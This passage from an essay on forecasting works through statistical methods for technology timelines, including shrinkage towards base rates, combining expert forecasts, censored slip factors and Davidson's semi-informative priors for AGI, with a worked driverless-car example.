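Other philosophers, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, deny that the warning should reduce Anton's confidence in B. In their view, he can be confident in the dose while doubting that his evidence supports it. Sliwa and Horowitz object that he could then treat many patients and, without checking any of the doses, count each one as right because he believed it was. From this apparently excellent record, he could conclude that the mushrooms had no effect on him.

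A forecaster has to estimate the 60 percent from a track record, and so has to choose which past forecasts to include. Christiano was too optimistic about robotaxis in 2016 and too pessimistic about AI at the mathematical olympiad. Correcting for these two errors would pull his next AI forecast in opposite directions, so the reference class problem also affects judgements of reliability.

Anton's example also suggests what a bad record cannot override. A colleague who had not eaten the breakfast could read the same charts and reasonably be sure of dose B. The executives' missed dates were a good reason to distrust their interpretation of test drives, but those misses did not make Waymo's crash reports less accurate. IIHS researchers could read the reports and classify the crashes themselves. A bad record should therefore count more against conclusions we have to take on trust than against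 measurements other people can check. Forecasting a date from those measurements still takes judgement, and the outsiders who do it have their own records to take into account.

### Testing a reference class

A forecaster should first count the independent cases in the reference class. Even if the true success rate were 45 percent, five independent attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time, so five failures out of five are not conclusive. Companies have missed more than five of their target dates for driverless cars, but those misses are far from independent.

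Closeness is harder to measure. Yudkowsky's rule helps if the forecaster considers only differences that could affect the outcome. Having a working service would change how long a launch took, but the colour of the cars wouldn't. None of the ten company forecasts came from a company that already had a working service, so Waymo's position in 2023 differed from theirs more than theirs differed from one another.

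It also matters whether someone chose the cases before knowing how they turned out. Brooks's chart does well on this test because it is based on a snapshot from before most of the forecasts had come due. Keenable's list of failed AI predictions does badly. Forecasters can guard against their own bias by writing down several acceptable classes of past cases before looking up any results, then reporting what each one implies. The choice of class hardly matters if the answers are close together. When they are as far apart as they were for the tenth city, where they ran from early 2024 to mid-2028, the forecast should have a wide range unless there is a good reason to prefer one class.

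Forecasters can also decide in advance what would remove a new case from the class. In 2018 a sceptic could have written that a driverless service would no longer count as only a promise once it had been open to the public for a year. Waymo's service near Phoenix met that condition in October 2021, more than four years before the company reached its tenth metropolitan area.

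## Formulas for correcting a forecast and combining it with a base rate

After choosing a reference class, a forecaster has to decide how far to move an estimate towards it. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, describe five steps for doing this. Their main example is a publisher forecasting how many copies a book will sell.

1. Choose a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated, such as other books on the same topic.
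2. Assess the distribution of outcomes in that class. Suppose these books sell 4,000 copies on average.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The publisher likes the manuscript and says 12,000.
4. Assess predictability, meaning the correlation between such estimates and outcomes. A publisher with no records can ask how often they would correctly pick the better seller of two books. If the answer is 80 percent, a rough value for the correlation is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.
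5. Correct the estimate by moving it towards the class average.

The correction is known as *shrinkage*:

corrected estimate = class mean + reliability × (intuitive estimate − class mean)

Here reliability is the correlation from step 4, so the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. If the publisher's impressions had nothing to do with sales, reliability would be 0 and every book would get a forecast of 4,000. If they predicted sales perfectly, reliability would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 12,000.

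People tend to skip this correction. A publisher who likes a manuscript more than 95 percent of others will usually predict sales in the top 5 percent, even though sales also depend on many things the publisher can't learn from the manuscript.

Corrected forecasts almost never predict an exceptional success, and an expert might object to this. Kahneman and Tversky accept the limitation, but reply that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. A forecast given as a range can still include exceptional outcomes. Under standard assumptions, the width of the range for one case equals the width of the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − reliability²). With a reliability of 0.6, the publisher's range should be 80 percent as wide as the range for all books on the topic, which is wider than most people would expect.

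Kahneman and Tversky count predicting when a new product will reach the market among the hard cases, because the projects look too different to compare. They suggest forecasting a percentage overrun instead of a total, since overruns depend on how realistic planners are. Slip factors similarly express delays relative to the planned time. They also warn that people who add a margin for delays rarely add enough, because they stay too close to their first number. They called the five steps of their correction procedure suggestions and had not tested them systematically.

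### Combining waiting times

Waiting times are lopsided because an event forecast for five years from now can come at most five years early, but it can come thirty years late. Taking the natural logarithm of each wait corrects for this, because half as long and twice as long are then equally far from the forecast. Suppose the logarithms of the waits in a reference class follow a bell curve around the logarithm of the class median. Their standard deviation is the *log spread*. With a log spread of 0.8, about two thirds of waits are within a factor of 2.2 of the median.

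An expert's forecast is a second, imperfect measurement of the same wait:

ln(forecast) = ln(actual wait) − ln(slip factor) + error

Multiplying the forecast by the slip factor removes its usual bias and leaves only the error, which has a log spread of its own. Bayes' rule then multiplies the bell curve for the class by the bell curve for the corrected forecast. If x is the logarithm of the wait, a and b are the logarithms of the class median and the corrected forecast, and s and t are their log spreads, the most probable x is the one that minimises

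(x − a)² / 2s² + (x − b)² / 2t²

The minimum is an average in which each source has a weight of one over its variance, the square of its log spread:

x = (a/s² + b/t²) / (1/s² + 1/t²)

combined log spread = 1 / √(1/s² + 1/t²)

In an invented example, the class median is 20 years, with a log spread of 0.8. An expert says 5 years, and such experts have a slip factor of 2.5 and a log spread of 0.9. The corrected forecast is 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 years. The class has a weight of 1/0.64 = 1.56 and the forecast a weight of 1/0.81 = 1.23, or 56 and 44 percent of the total. The combined logarithm is 0.56 × 3.00 + 0.44 × 2.53 = 2.79, which is about 16 years. The combined log spread is 0.60, which gives an 80 percent chance of a wait between 8 and 35 years.

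Changing the log spreads moves the answer towards whichever source is more precise:

| Log spread of class | Log spread of forecast | Combined median (years) | 80% range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 13.2 | 9–19 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 16.3 | 8–35 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 18.7 | 7–49 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 18.5 | 12–30 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 14.2 | 5–38 |

The median always stays between 12.5 and 20 years. Leaving out the slip factor would have lowered the original answer from 16.3 to 10.8 years, a bigger effect than any of these changes to the spreads, so in this example getting the bias right matters more than fine-tuning the weights.

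This is the same shrinkage as in the book example. The forecast's weight of 0.44 is the square of its correlation with the outcomes, 0.66. The combined log spread is also the same, since 0.8 × √(1 − 0.44) = 0.60. Kahneman and Tversky multiply by the correlation itself because they start from intuitive estimates that already have the same spread as the outcomes, whereas the errors in raw forecasts make them vary more than the outcomes do.

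The forecast's log spread should come from a record of past errors, not from the range the expert states. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98 percent sure of, the truth typically falls outside those ranges more than a quarter of the time. The formula assumes that the event will happen eventually. If 40 percent of the class never finished, as with Fox's curriculum teams, the forecaster should state the chance of never finishing separately and use the formula only for the cases that finish.

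### Two ways to read a track record

A track record can answer two different questions, and forecasters can easily confuse the answers. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, separated them for weather forecasts, and Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, explains the distinction. Here is an invented record of 100 planned launches and an expert who said whether each would be on time:

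| | On time | Late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert said yes | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Expert said no | 4 | 56 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

When the expert said yes, 16 of 40 launches were on time, or 40 percent. If the next launch comes from the same class and the expert says yes, the final estimate is 40 percent. Replacing a forecast with how often the event happened after similar forecasts is called *recalibration*. The resulting estimate already includes the base rate.

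The forecaster can also ask how often the expert said yes when launches turned out to be on time, and how often when they were late. The answers, 80 percent and 30 percent, give a likelihood ratio of 2.7. The forecaster then multiplies this ratio by the prior odds. The base rate is 20 percent, or odds of 0.25, so the posterior odds are 0.67 and the probability is again 40 percent.

Suppose someone finds the 40 percent and then multiplies its odds by the odds for the base rate, the 20 percent of launches that are on time. The result is odds of 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17, or a probability of 14 percent. That must be wrong, because a yes from a fairly good expert should not lower the probability below the original 20 percent. The person has counted the base rate twice, since the 40 percent already includes it. Averaging 40 and 20 percent to get 30 is a milder version of the same mistake.

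The likelihood ratio is more useful when the base rate changes. In a class where half of launches are on time, the prior odds are 1 and a yes from this expert gives a probability of 73 percent, so the old figure of 40 percent would be far too low. Brown warns against comparing the share of false alarms between places where the event is not equally common, because that share depends heavily on the base rate. Using the likelihood ratio in a new class still assumes that the expert can tell on-time launches from the rest equally well there.

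Slip factors raise the same problem. In the 16-year example, the factor of 2.5 described the forecasts people made for projects of a given length, so projects that took 12.5 years had typically been forecast to take 5. Among all projects forecast to take five years, the median would be 16.3 years, a slip factor of about 3.3. The factor is higher because the typical forecast in this class is 8 years, so the five-year forecasts include many that are short by mistake.

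In that case 16.3 years is already the final estimate. Combining it with the class median again would give 17.5 years and reduce the log spread from 0.60 to 0.48. The median would hardly change, but the range would be too narrow.

The slip factors of about two for driverless-car companies came from tracking a list of forecasts to their outcomes. Doubling the time a similar company says it needs is therefore a rough recalibration. This already accounts for driverless launches usually running late, so a forecaster who has done it shouldn't push the date back again for that reason.

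Experts may also have used the base rate before giving their probability, so the decision maker needs to find out what went into it. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) quotes a 1974 remark by Morris that an expert's probability represents what the expert knows, but "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information".

### Forecasts that have not come true yet

An average of known slip factors leaves out forecasts that are still unfulfilled, such as Ford's and Lyft's. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, because we know only that the final slip factor will be higher than the current one.

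Survival analysis can include censored forecasts, which had not come true when we last observed them, just as it includes patients who are still alive at the end of a medical study. In the simplest version, the Kaplan–Meier method, we order the forecasts by slip factor. At each slip factor where a forecast came true, we calculate the fraction of pending forecasts that did not, and we multiply these fractions together. A censored forecast counts as pending until the last point at which we observed it, then drops out.

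The table applies this to the four late company claims and the two censored ones, using 2.3 as the middle of General Motors' range.

| Forecast | Slip factor | Still waiting | Came true? | Estimated share unfulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson | 1.3 | 6 | Yes | 5/6 = 83% |
| Brin | 1.6 | 5 | Yes | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| Ford | 1.9 or more | 4 | Not yet | 67% |
| Lyft | 2.0 or more | 3 | Not yet | 67% |
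| General Motors | 2.3 | 2 | Yes | 67% × 1/2 = 33% |
| Musk | 3.6 | 1 | Yes | 0% |

The median slip factor is 2.3, where the estimated share falls below half. The median of the four completed forecasts is only 1.95. Treating Ford's and Lyft's forecasts as if they came true today also gives 1.95, so this doesn't remove the bias. Fitting a bell curve to the logarithms of the slip factors also gives about 2.3, if each censored forecast contributes the probability that its slip factor will exceed its current value.

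The method assumes that a censored forecast has the same prospects as others that have waited equally long. This is doubtful for Ford, which has closed its self-driving venture. If neither Ford's nor Lyft's forecast ever comes true, the median slip factor of the six forecasts is between 2.3 and 3.6. The last row is also unreliable, since the share falls to zero only because Musk's forecast has the largest slip factor in the table. This doesn't show that every forecast comes true by 3.6 times its predicted wait.

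### Averaging probabilities or log odds

When several people give probabilities for the same event, the simplest way to combine them is to average them. Another is to convert each probability p to log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), average those and convert back. If two forecasters say 30 and 80 percent, averaging the probabilities gives 55 percent and averaging the log odds gives 57. The methods differ more when one forecast is extreme. For 50 and 1 percent, the averages are 26 and 9 percent, because a very low probability counts as strong evidence on the log-odds scale.

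Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule is exactly right. Averaging probabilities is right when the forecasts describe alternative situations and only one of them applies. For example, if a launch has an 80 percent chance of happening with a permit and a 30 percent chance without one, and the permit is as likely to be granted as refused, the overall chance is 55 percent. Averaging log odds is right when the forecasters repeat the same evidence, or when each has separate evidence but reports log odds twice as large as that evidence justifies.

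Neither average is right when well-calibrated forecasters start from the same base rate and have independent evidence. The forecaster should then multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds once, so that the base rate doesn't count twice:

combined odds = odds of A × odds of B / prior odds

Suppose two experts with the record in the launch table both say yes, and their evidence is independent. Each yes alone implies a probability of 40 percent, or odds of 0.67. Multiplying the two odds and dividing by the prior odds of 0.25 gives 0.67 × 0.67 / 0.25 = 1.8, or 64 percent. This is higher than either estimate because each expert gives a separate reason to move up from 20 percent. Both averages would stay at 40 percent. Multiplying the odds without dividing by the prior odds would give 31 percent, which is lower than either estimate.

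*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is never ideal because it does not pool the forecasters' separate information. A common remedy is to *extremize*, or multiply the averaged log odds by a number above 1. Tammet and colleagues report that this improved scores in studies of forecasting tournaments. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, for a method similar to averaging log odds, moving the average slightly away from 50 percent is more likely to help than to hurt when forecasters have different amounts of information.

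When the base rate is low, the usual adjustment can move a forecast in the wrong direction. With the two launch experts, multiplying the averaged log odds by 1.5 would lower the forecast from 40 to 35 percent, although the correct answer is 64 percent. The multiplication moves the forecast away from 50 percent, when it should move away from the base rate of 20 percent. This error matters for new technologies because their chance of arriving in any given year is often low.

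The choice of average has made little difference for AI forecasters. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting on real events, reports a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.194 for averaged log odds and 0.197 for the median forecast, with a margin of error of about 0.023. For an AI system that makes ten forecasts per question, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports scores of 0.1140 for the mean and 0.1138 for the median. Both were much better than a single forecast picked at random.

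*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) proves that the Brier score of an averaged probability is never worse than the average of the separate scores. If two forecasts give an event probabilities of 20 and 60 percent and it happens, they score 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40. Their averaged forecast of 40 percent gets a better (lower) score of 0.36. The best individual forecast can still beat the averaged one, as the 60 percent forecast does here.

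Learned weights may improve a combined forecast. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted weights for pairs of AI forecasters on one set of questions and tested them on another. In 11 of 16 groups, they found a pair of weaker forecasters that matched or beat the strongest individual. Some of that success may be luck, since there were 1,121 pairs across the groups. Adding more models did not consistently help.

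### Weighting experts by test questions

The statistician Roger Cooke developed a way to weight human experts without waiting for the event they are forecasting. The experts answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers already know or soon will. For each question, they give a median and a range they are 90 percent sure contains the answer. Cooke's method scores each expert on how well the true answers fit their stated probabilities and on how narrow their ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to set the expert's weight. Experts therefore can't earn a high weight with ranges that are too wide to be useful or that miss the true answer too often.

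Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared weighted and equal-weight combinations of expert forecasts in 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts failed a standard statistical test of whether their probabilities fitted the answers. The researchers repeatedly set the weights using about 80 percent of a study's questions and scored the combinations on the rest. The weighted combination did better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance less than one time in a million.

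Most of that gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted combination had slightly lower statistical accuracy than the equal-weight one, but its narrower ranges more than made up for this.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the experts differed in skill. For each study, they randomly swapped answers between the experts on the panel a thousand times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95 percent of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

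Combining experts' full distributions with equal weights gives much of the benefit of weighting them by performance. Averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted combination, and 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, but the medians of the combined distributions were close to the correct answer of 200.

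These results come from the method's inventor and his colleagues, and they measure performance on test questions. Colson and Cooke acknowledge in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that experts' answers to the questions the studies were meant to address can seldom be checked. This problem is worse for forecasts of new technology. An organiser could test driverless-car experts on how many miles Waymo will drive next quarter, but a good score may be weak evidence of how accurate their forecasts are for twenty years ahead. Writing good test questions also takes time, and Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding.

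### Shared information

The log-time formula can include more experts by adding one over each expert's variance, but only if their errors are independent. Experts who read the same announcements and talk to the same engineers are likely to make the same mistakes. The formula used earlier to discount Musk's repeated forecasts corrects for this by giving the effective number of independent experts. Dividing one expert's variance by that number gives the variance of the experts' average forecast.

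Suppose ten experts instead of one give the five-year forecast in the earlier example:

| Experts | Correlation of errors | Combined median (years) | 80% range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 16.3 | 8–35 |
| 10 | 0 | 13.2 | 9–19 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 8–33 |

With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. A forecaster who treated the ten as independent would nearly rule out a wait of more than 20 years, even though such a wait would still be quite likely. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* also found that the combined forecast is quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are.

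The correlation is hard to know in advance. Cooke and colleagues report that very few experts had strongly correlated errors in older studies that used Cooke's method. Peng and colleagues cite evidence that the forecasts of leading AI models can be highly correlated, so a weaker model that differs from them may add more than another strong one. Performance weights don't solve this, because two experts can score well on test questions and still rely on the same report for the question that matters.

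Asking experts more questions can improve the combined forecast. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) gives an example in which no formula that uses only the forecasts can guarantee a meaningful improvement on the prior estimate, but one additional question makes the best possible combination achievable. For a driverless launch, an organiser could ask each expert how many years away they would have put it before seeing the company's announcement. If ten experts all moved from about twelve years to five after reading it, their agreement on five years mostly reflects one piece of evidence, the announcement.

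## What years of waiting imply, tested on driverless cars

The formulas for combining forecasts need a base rate, and a technology that nobody has built may not have an obvious one. But we usually know roughly how long people have been trying to build it. How much a long run of failures should lower a forecast depends mostly on how hard the task looked before anyone tried, though sceptics often treat any such run as a strong reason to expect more failures.

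### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows nothing about the sun except that it has risen on each of the past N days. The sun has risen on 100 percent of those days, but three sunrises in a row would not justify certainty about a fourth. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising every day, and that before the first day every value of this chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Updating on N sunrises with Bayes' rule then gives *Laplace's rule of succession*:

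chance of a sunrise tomorrow = (N + 1) / (N + 2)

The result is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise. After three real sunrises, the chance of a fourth is 4/5.

If a technology has not arrived, its record contains only failures. After n failed years, the imaginary success gives a chance of 1 / (n + 2) for the next year. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop in 1956, researchers had failed for 64 years by 2020, so the chance for the next year was 1/66. The chance of 16 more failed years was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81. That leaves a 20 percent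 chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this figure because of what the rule implies about 1956. With no failures yet, the rule gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is too hopeful for an ambitious research project. The forecast for 2036 starts from the same optimistic odds, and the calculation lowers them only for the failures so far.

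The answer also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, which is an arbitrary choice. The chance of AGI within the first ten years is 91 percent with one-year attempts, 83 percent with two-year attempts, and 99 percent with one-month attempts.

The common rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has suffers from the same flaw. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for one month. It will almost certainly stand for much longer than another month, because we know how long buildings usually last. The rule works reasonably well only for things that have already lasted far longer than anyone expected.

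### Davidson's generalisation

Davidson replaces Laplace's starting chance of one half with a number that the forecaster chooses. This is the *first-trial probability*, f, the chance given to success in the first year of effort before any failures are seen. The imaginary record still contains one success, which he calls a virtual success, but it now contains 1/f − 1 failures. With f = 1/20, for example, the forecaster starts as if one out of 20 earlier attempts had succeeded. After n real failures, the chance for the next year is

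1 / (1/f + n)

Multiplying the chances of failure for m further years, as in the AGI example, gives

chance of success within m more years = m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With f = 1/20, the chance of success in the first year is 5 percent. After ten failed years, the next year's chance falls only to 1/30, or 3.3 percent. The formula also gives a total chance of one half after 1/f − 1 years, which makes f easier to interpret. Choosing 1/20 means giving the technology an even chance of arriving within 19 years of the first attempt.

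The effect of past failures is clearest in odds. The odds of success within m more years are m / (1/f − 1 + n), so n failures multiply the original odds by

(1/f − 1) / (1/f − 1 + n)

This factor is the same however far ahead the forecast looks.

| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | Factor after 10 failed years | Factor after 50 failed years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 0.09 | 0.02 |
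| 1/20 | 19 years | 0.66 | 0.28 |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Failure so far should change someone's forecast only if they expected success by now. Someone who thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take three centuries should barely have changed their mind after 50 years without it. Davidson concludes that the failures up to 2020 can't by themselves justify a probability much below 5 percent for AGI by 2036. Anyone with a probability that low must have expected, before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

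Using one virtual success is also a choice. With v virtual successes and a starting chance of f, the chance for the next year after n failures is 1 / (1/f + n/v), so a smaller v makes the chance fall faster. If the starting chance is 1/100, 50 failures lower it to 1/150 with v = 1, to 1/600 with v = 0.1, and only to 1/105 with v = 10. Davidson thinks 1/600 is an overreaction, because 50 failures in a row are not surprising when each attempt had a 1 percent chance. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1, and uses 1 for most of his results.

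### Choosing the first-trial probability for AGI

No formula supplies f. Davidson looks for it in four reference classes and calls all four arguments fairly weak.

| Reference class | Evidence | Suggested f | Relevance, in Davidson's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3,000; perhaps 1/300, or 1/50 on an optimistic reading | Highest |
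| Technologies that transformed work and society | He assumes two in history | Below 1/130 | Moderate |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | He assumes ten, and expects fewer than half of one to arrive per decade | Below 1/100 | Low |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture had a chance of about 1 in 170 of being solved each year | About 1/170 | Lowest |

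The class he considers most relevant also includes only successes, so it leaves out the fields that tried and failed. To allow for this, he uses a conservative central estimate of 1/300, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. After 64 failed years, 1/300 gives a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and the ends of the range give 1.5 and 9 percent.

The start year matters much less when f is this low. Starting the count in 2000, when computers with roughly the processing power of a brain first became affordable, raises the forecast for 2036 only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. With f = 1/50, the same change raises it from 12 to 19 percent. The later start removes the same 44 failures in both cases, but each failure had lowered the forecast more under the higher f, which assumes early success is more likely.

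One could also argue that people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC. Counting every year since then equally would reduce the chance to about 0.2 percent. But technology advanced very slowly for most of that time, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, which makes the period before 1956 equivalent to between 139 and 220 modern years. With f = 1/300, the chance by 2036 is then about 3 percent.

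### Counting effort instead of years

A year when thousands of people work on a problem should probably count for more than a year when a dozen do, so Davidson tries two other definitions of an attempt.

One definition of a trial is a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI. He uses percentages because he is unsure even of the order of magnitude of the work required, and because he thinks each 1 percent improvement in the technology has roughly the same chance of success. He sets the new first-trial probability so that a field growing by 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research, would get the same forecast as it would from counting calendar years. AI research was growing by about 11 percent a year, so each year contained more trials than in an average field. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 to 8 percent.

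The other definition is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare this with research effort, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. Researchers' total years of work roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. This gives an 11 percent chance by 2036. Averaging it with estimates based on the computation in a human brain and in the evolution of animals raises it to 15 percent.

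The higher figures depend on further forecasts. Davidson had to guess how much the largest AI system would cost to train by 2036, and he considered amounts from $100 million to $100 billion. A forecaster who switches from years to computing power therefore loses some of the simplicity of counting failures.

Davidson's final estimate in 2021 was an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. He gave 30 percent of the initial weight to each way of counting attempts and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible, then adjusted the weights for the failures so far. Other inputs he found plausible gave from 1 to 18 percent by 2036. Karnofsky used the 20 percent figure as the starting point for one of his burdens of proof.

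These figures deliberately ignore what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and heard each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI. The result is a prior, which forecasters still have to update with direct evidence.

Davidson also calculated what his estimate would be if AGI had not arrived by 2025. It falls from 8 to 4.6 percent, mostly because fewer years are left before 2036. If we count calendar years and use f = 1/300, the five extra years of failure lower the chance of success in 11 years only from 2.94 to 2.90 percent.

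### If the goal may be impossible

The formula assumes that success will come eventually if people keep trying. A forecaster who doubts this can set aside an initial probability w that the goal is impossible. Each failure then makes impossibility more likely. If F is the factor by which past failures multiply the odds, the updated probability is

w / (w + (1 − w) × F)

This works because F is also the chance, judged at the start, that a possible goal would still be unmet after n years.

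With w = 20 percent and f = 1/300, the 64 failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible only to 23 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2 to 3.2 percent. With f = 1/10, the same failures raise the probability that AGI is impossible to 67 percent, and the chance by 2036 falls from 18 to 6 percent. A person who thought AGI would be easy if it was possible at all should by now suspect that it is impossible. Davidson finds such a large change implausible, which he takes as another reason to prefer a low first-trial probability.

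### What counts as the first trial

The formula gives the first year of effort a better chance of success than any later year, which is hard to believe of any complicated invention. Readers argued about this in the comments on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, Epoch AI's 2022 summary of Davidson's method. One wrote that early attempts at an invention have essentially no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. This reader considered the whole model useless, since there is no clear "first trial" whose probability anyone could estimate.

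Another reader answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for his light bulb's filament. Any test might have worked, and a suitable cotton thread would have worked whenever he tried it. The critic replied that Edison's search was only the last stage of inventing the bulb. An inventor had patented an incandescent bulb about 40 years earlier, and thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could not have made one in centuries of trying.

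The critic is right about the history of the light bulb as a whole, but not about Edison's search, where the reply is correct. It matters which of these two histories a new technology resembles, and we often can't tell until the technology has arrived.

Davidson accepts that the early probabilities are unrealistic, and tests how much this affects later ones. He divides AGI into several independent tasks, all of which researchers must complete, which makes success very unlikely at first. He then adjusts the difficulty of each task so that the chance of AGI in the first hundred years stays at 25 percent. With two tasks, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, and with a hundred tasks it rises to 6.9 percent.

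The differences are small because the calculation assumes only that at least one task remains. The figure should be much lower if three hard tasks are known to remain, and higher if only one easy task is. Direct evidence can help establish how many tasks remain, and driverless cars had visibly completed some of theirs by 2023.

### A calculation for ten cities

This exercise applies the method to a single event, also the subject of Christiano's bets, in which members of the public can take driverless rides in ten US cities. It illustrates the method but does not test it, because the likelihood ratios were chosen in hindsight.

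The count begins in the middle of 2009, the year Google started its driverless-car project. A first-trial probability of 1/20 implies an even chance of success by mid-2028. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area in February 2026, close enough to that date to make this value suspiciously convenient too, so the calculation needs repeating with other values.

By mid-2016, seven years had passed without success. The chance of success within the next seven, by mid-2023, was 7 / (19 + 7 + 7), or 21 percent.

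The direct evidence in 2016 was mostly test driving. Google's cars were covering long distances on public roads with a person at the wheel, and other companies were starting similar programmes. Testing had perhaps a 90 percent chance of getting this far by 2016 if ten cities were going to have the service by 2023, and say a 45 percent chance if the service was still ten or twenty years away. The likelihood ratio is then 2, which raises the forecast from 21 to 35 percent.

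Some evidence from that period doesn't belong in the ratio. Google's rate of one human takeover per 5,100 miles covers all of 2016, so it wasn't available by the middle of that year. Company launch dates and one-off demonstration rides were available, but their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

By mid-2023 there had been 14 failed years, and the chance of success by mid-2028 was 5 / (19 + 14 + 5), or 13 percent. The evidence was now much better. Waymo had been carrying the public near Phoenix without drivers for almost three years, Cruise was selling night rides in San Francisco, and Waymo had reported on its first million driverless miles. If ten cities were going to have the service within five years, the chance that at least one would already have it was perhaps 80 percent. If they were not, the chance of a public service lasting this long was perhaps 8 percent. The ratio is 10, which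 raises the forecast from 13 to 60 percent.

A higher ratio would be hard to defend, because Phoenix was still the only city that clearly met the terms of Christiano's bets, and the service had worked for years without spreading much. The forecast has to leave out events from later in 2023, such as the favourable injury data and the crash that took Cruise off the road. The ratio of 2 from 2016 should not be multiplied in either, since a working service already implies successful test driving.

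### The scores

Scoring the executives' dates requires assigning them a probability. In 2016 Ford and Lyft promised large changes by 2021, and in 2023 Musk expected full self-driving within the year. These statements were about their own companies, but someone who believed them would have been confident of ten cities by both deadlines. The table uses 90 percent for that confidence. Brier scores are in brackets, and lower is better.

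| Forecast | Made in 2016 for mid-2023 (did not happen) | Made in 2023 for mid-2028 (happened) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate from waiting time alone | 21% (0.04) | 13% (0.75) | 0.40 |
| Base rate and object-level evidence | 35% (0.12) | 60% (0.16) | 0.14 |
| Executives' dates | 90% (0.81) | 90% (0.01) | 0.41 |
| 50 percent every time | 50% (0.25) | 50% (0.25) | 0.25 |

The base rate alone did about as badly as the executives, and worse than always saying 50 percent. It gave the best forecast in 2016, when adding the evidence moved the probability in the wrong direction. It gave the worst in 2023, because its probability had fallen while the service was becoming much more likely. Most of that fall came from shortening the forecast period from seven years to five. A five-year forecast in 2016 would have been 16 percent, so the seven further failures lowered the probability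 only from 16 to 13 percent.

Changing the first-trial probability matters less than adding the evidence:

| First-trial probability | Even chance by | 2016 forecast, without and with evidence | 2023 forecast, without and with evidence | Average score, without and with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Mid-2018 | 30%, 47% | 18%, 68% | 0.38, 0.16 |
| 1/20 | Mid-2028 | 21%, 35% | 13%, 60% | 0.40, 0.14 |
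| 1/50 | Mid-2058 | 11%, 20% | 7%, 44% | 0.44, 0.18 |

The other inputs have modest effects too. Engineers were working on driverless cars long before 2009, and counting from 1989 with f = 1/20 would lower the combined forecasts to 23 and 49 percent. If we initially assigned a 10 percent probability to the service never being able to reach ten cities, the 2023 base rate would fall from 13 to 11 percent.

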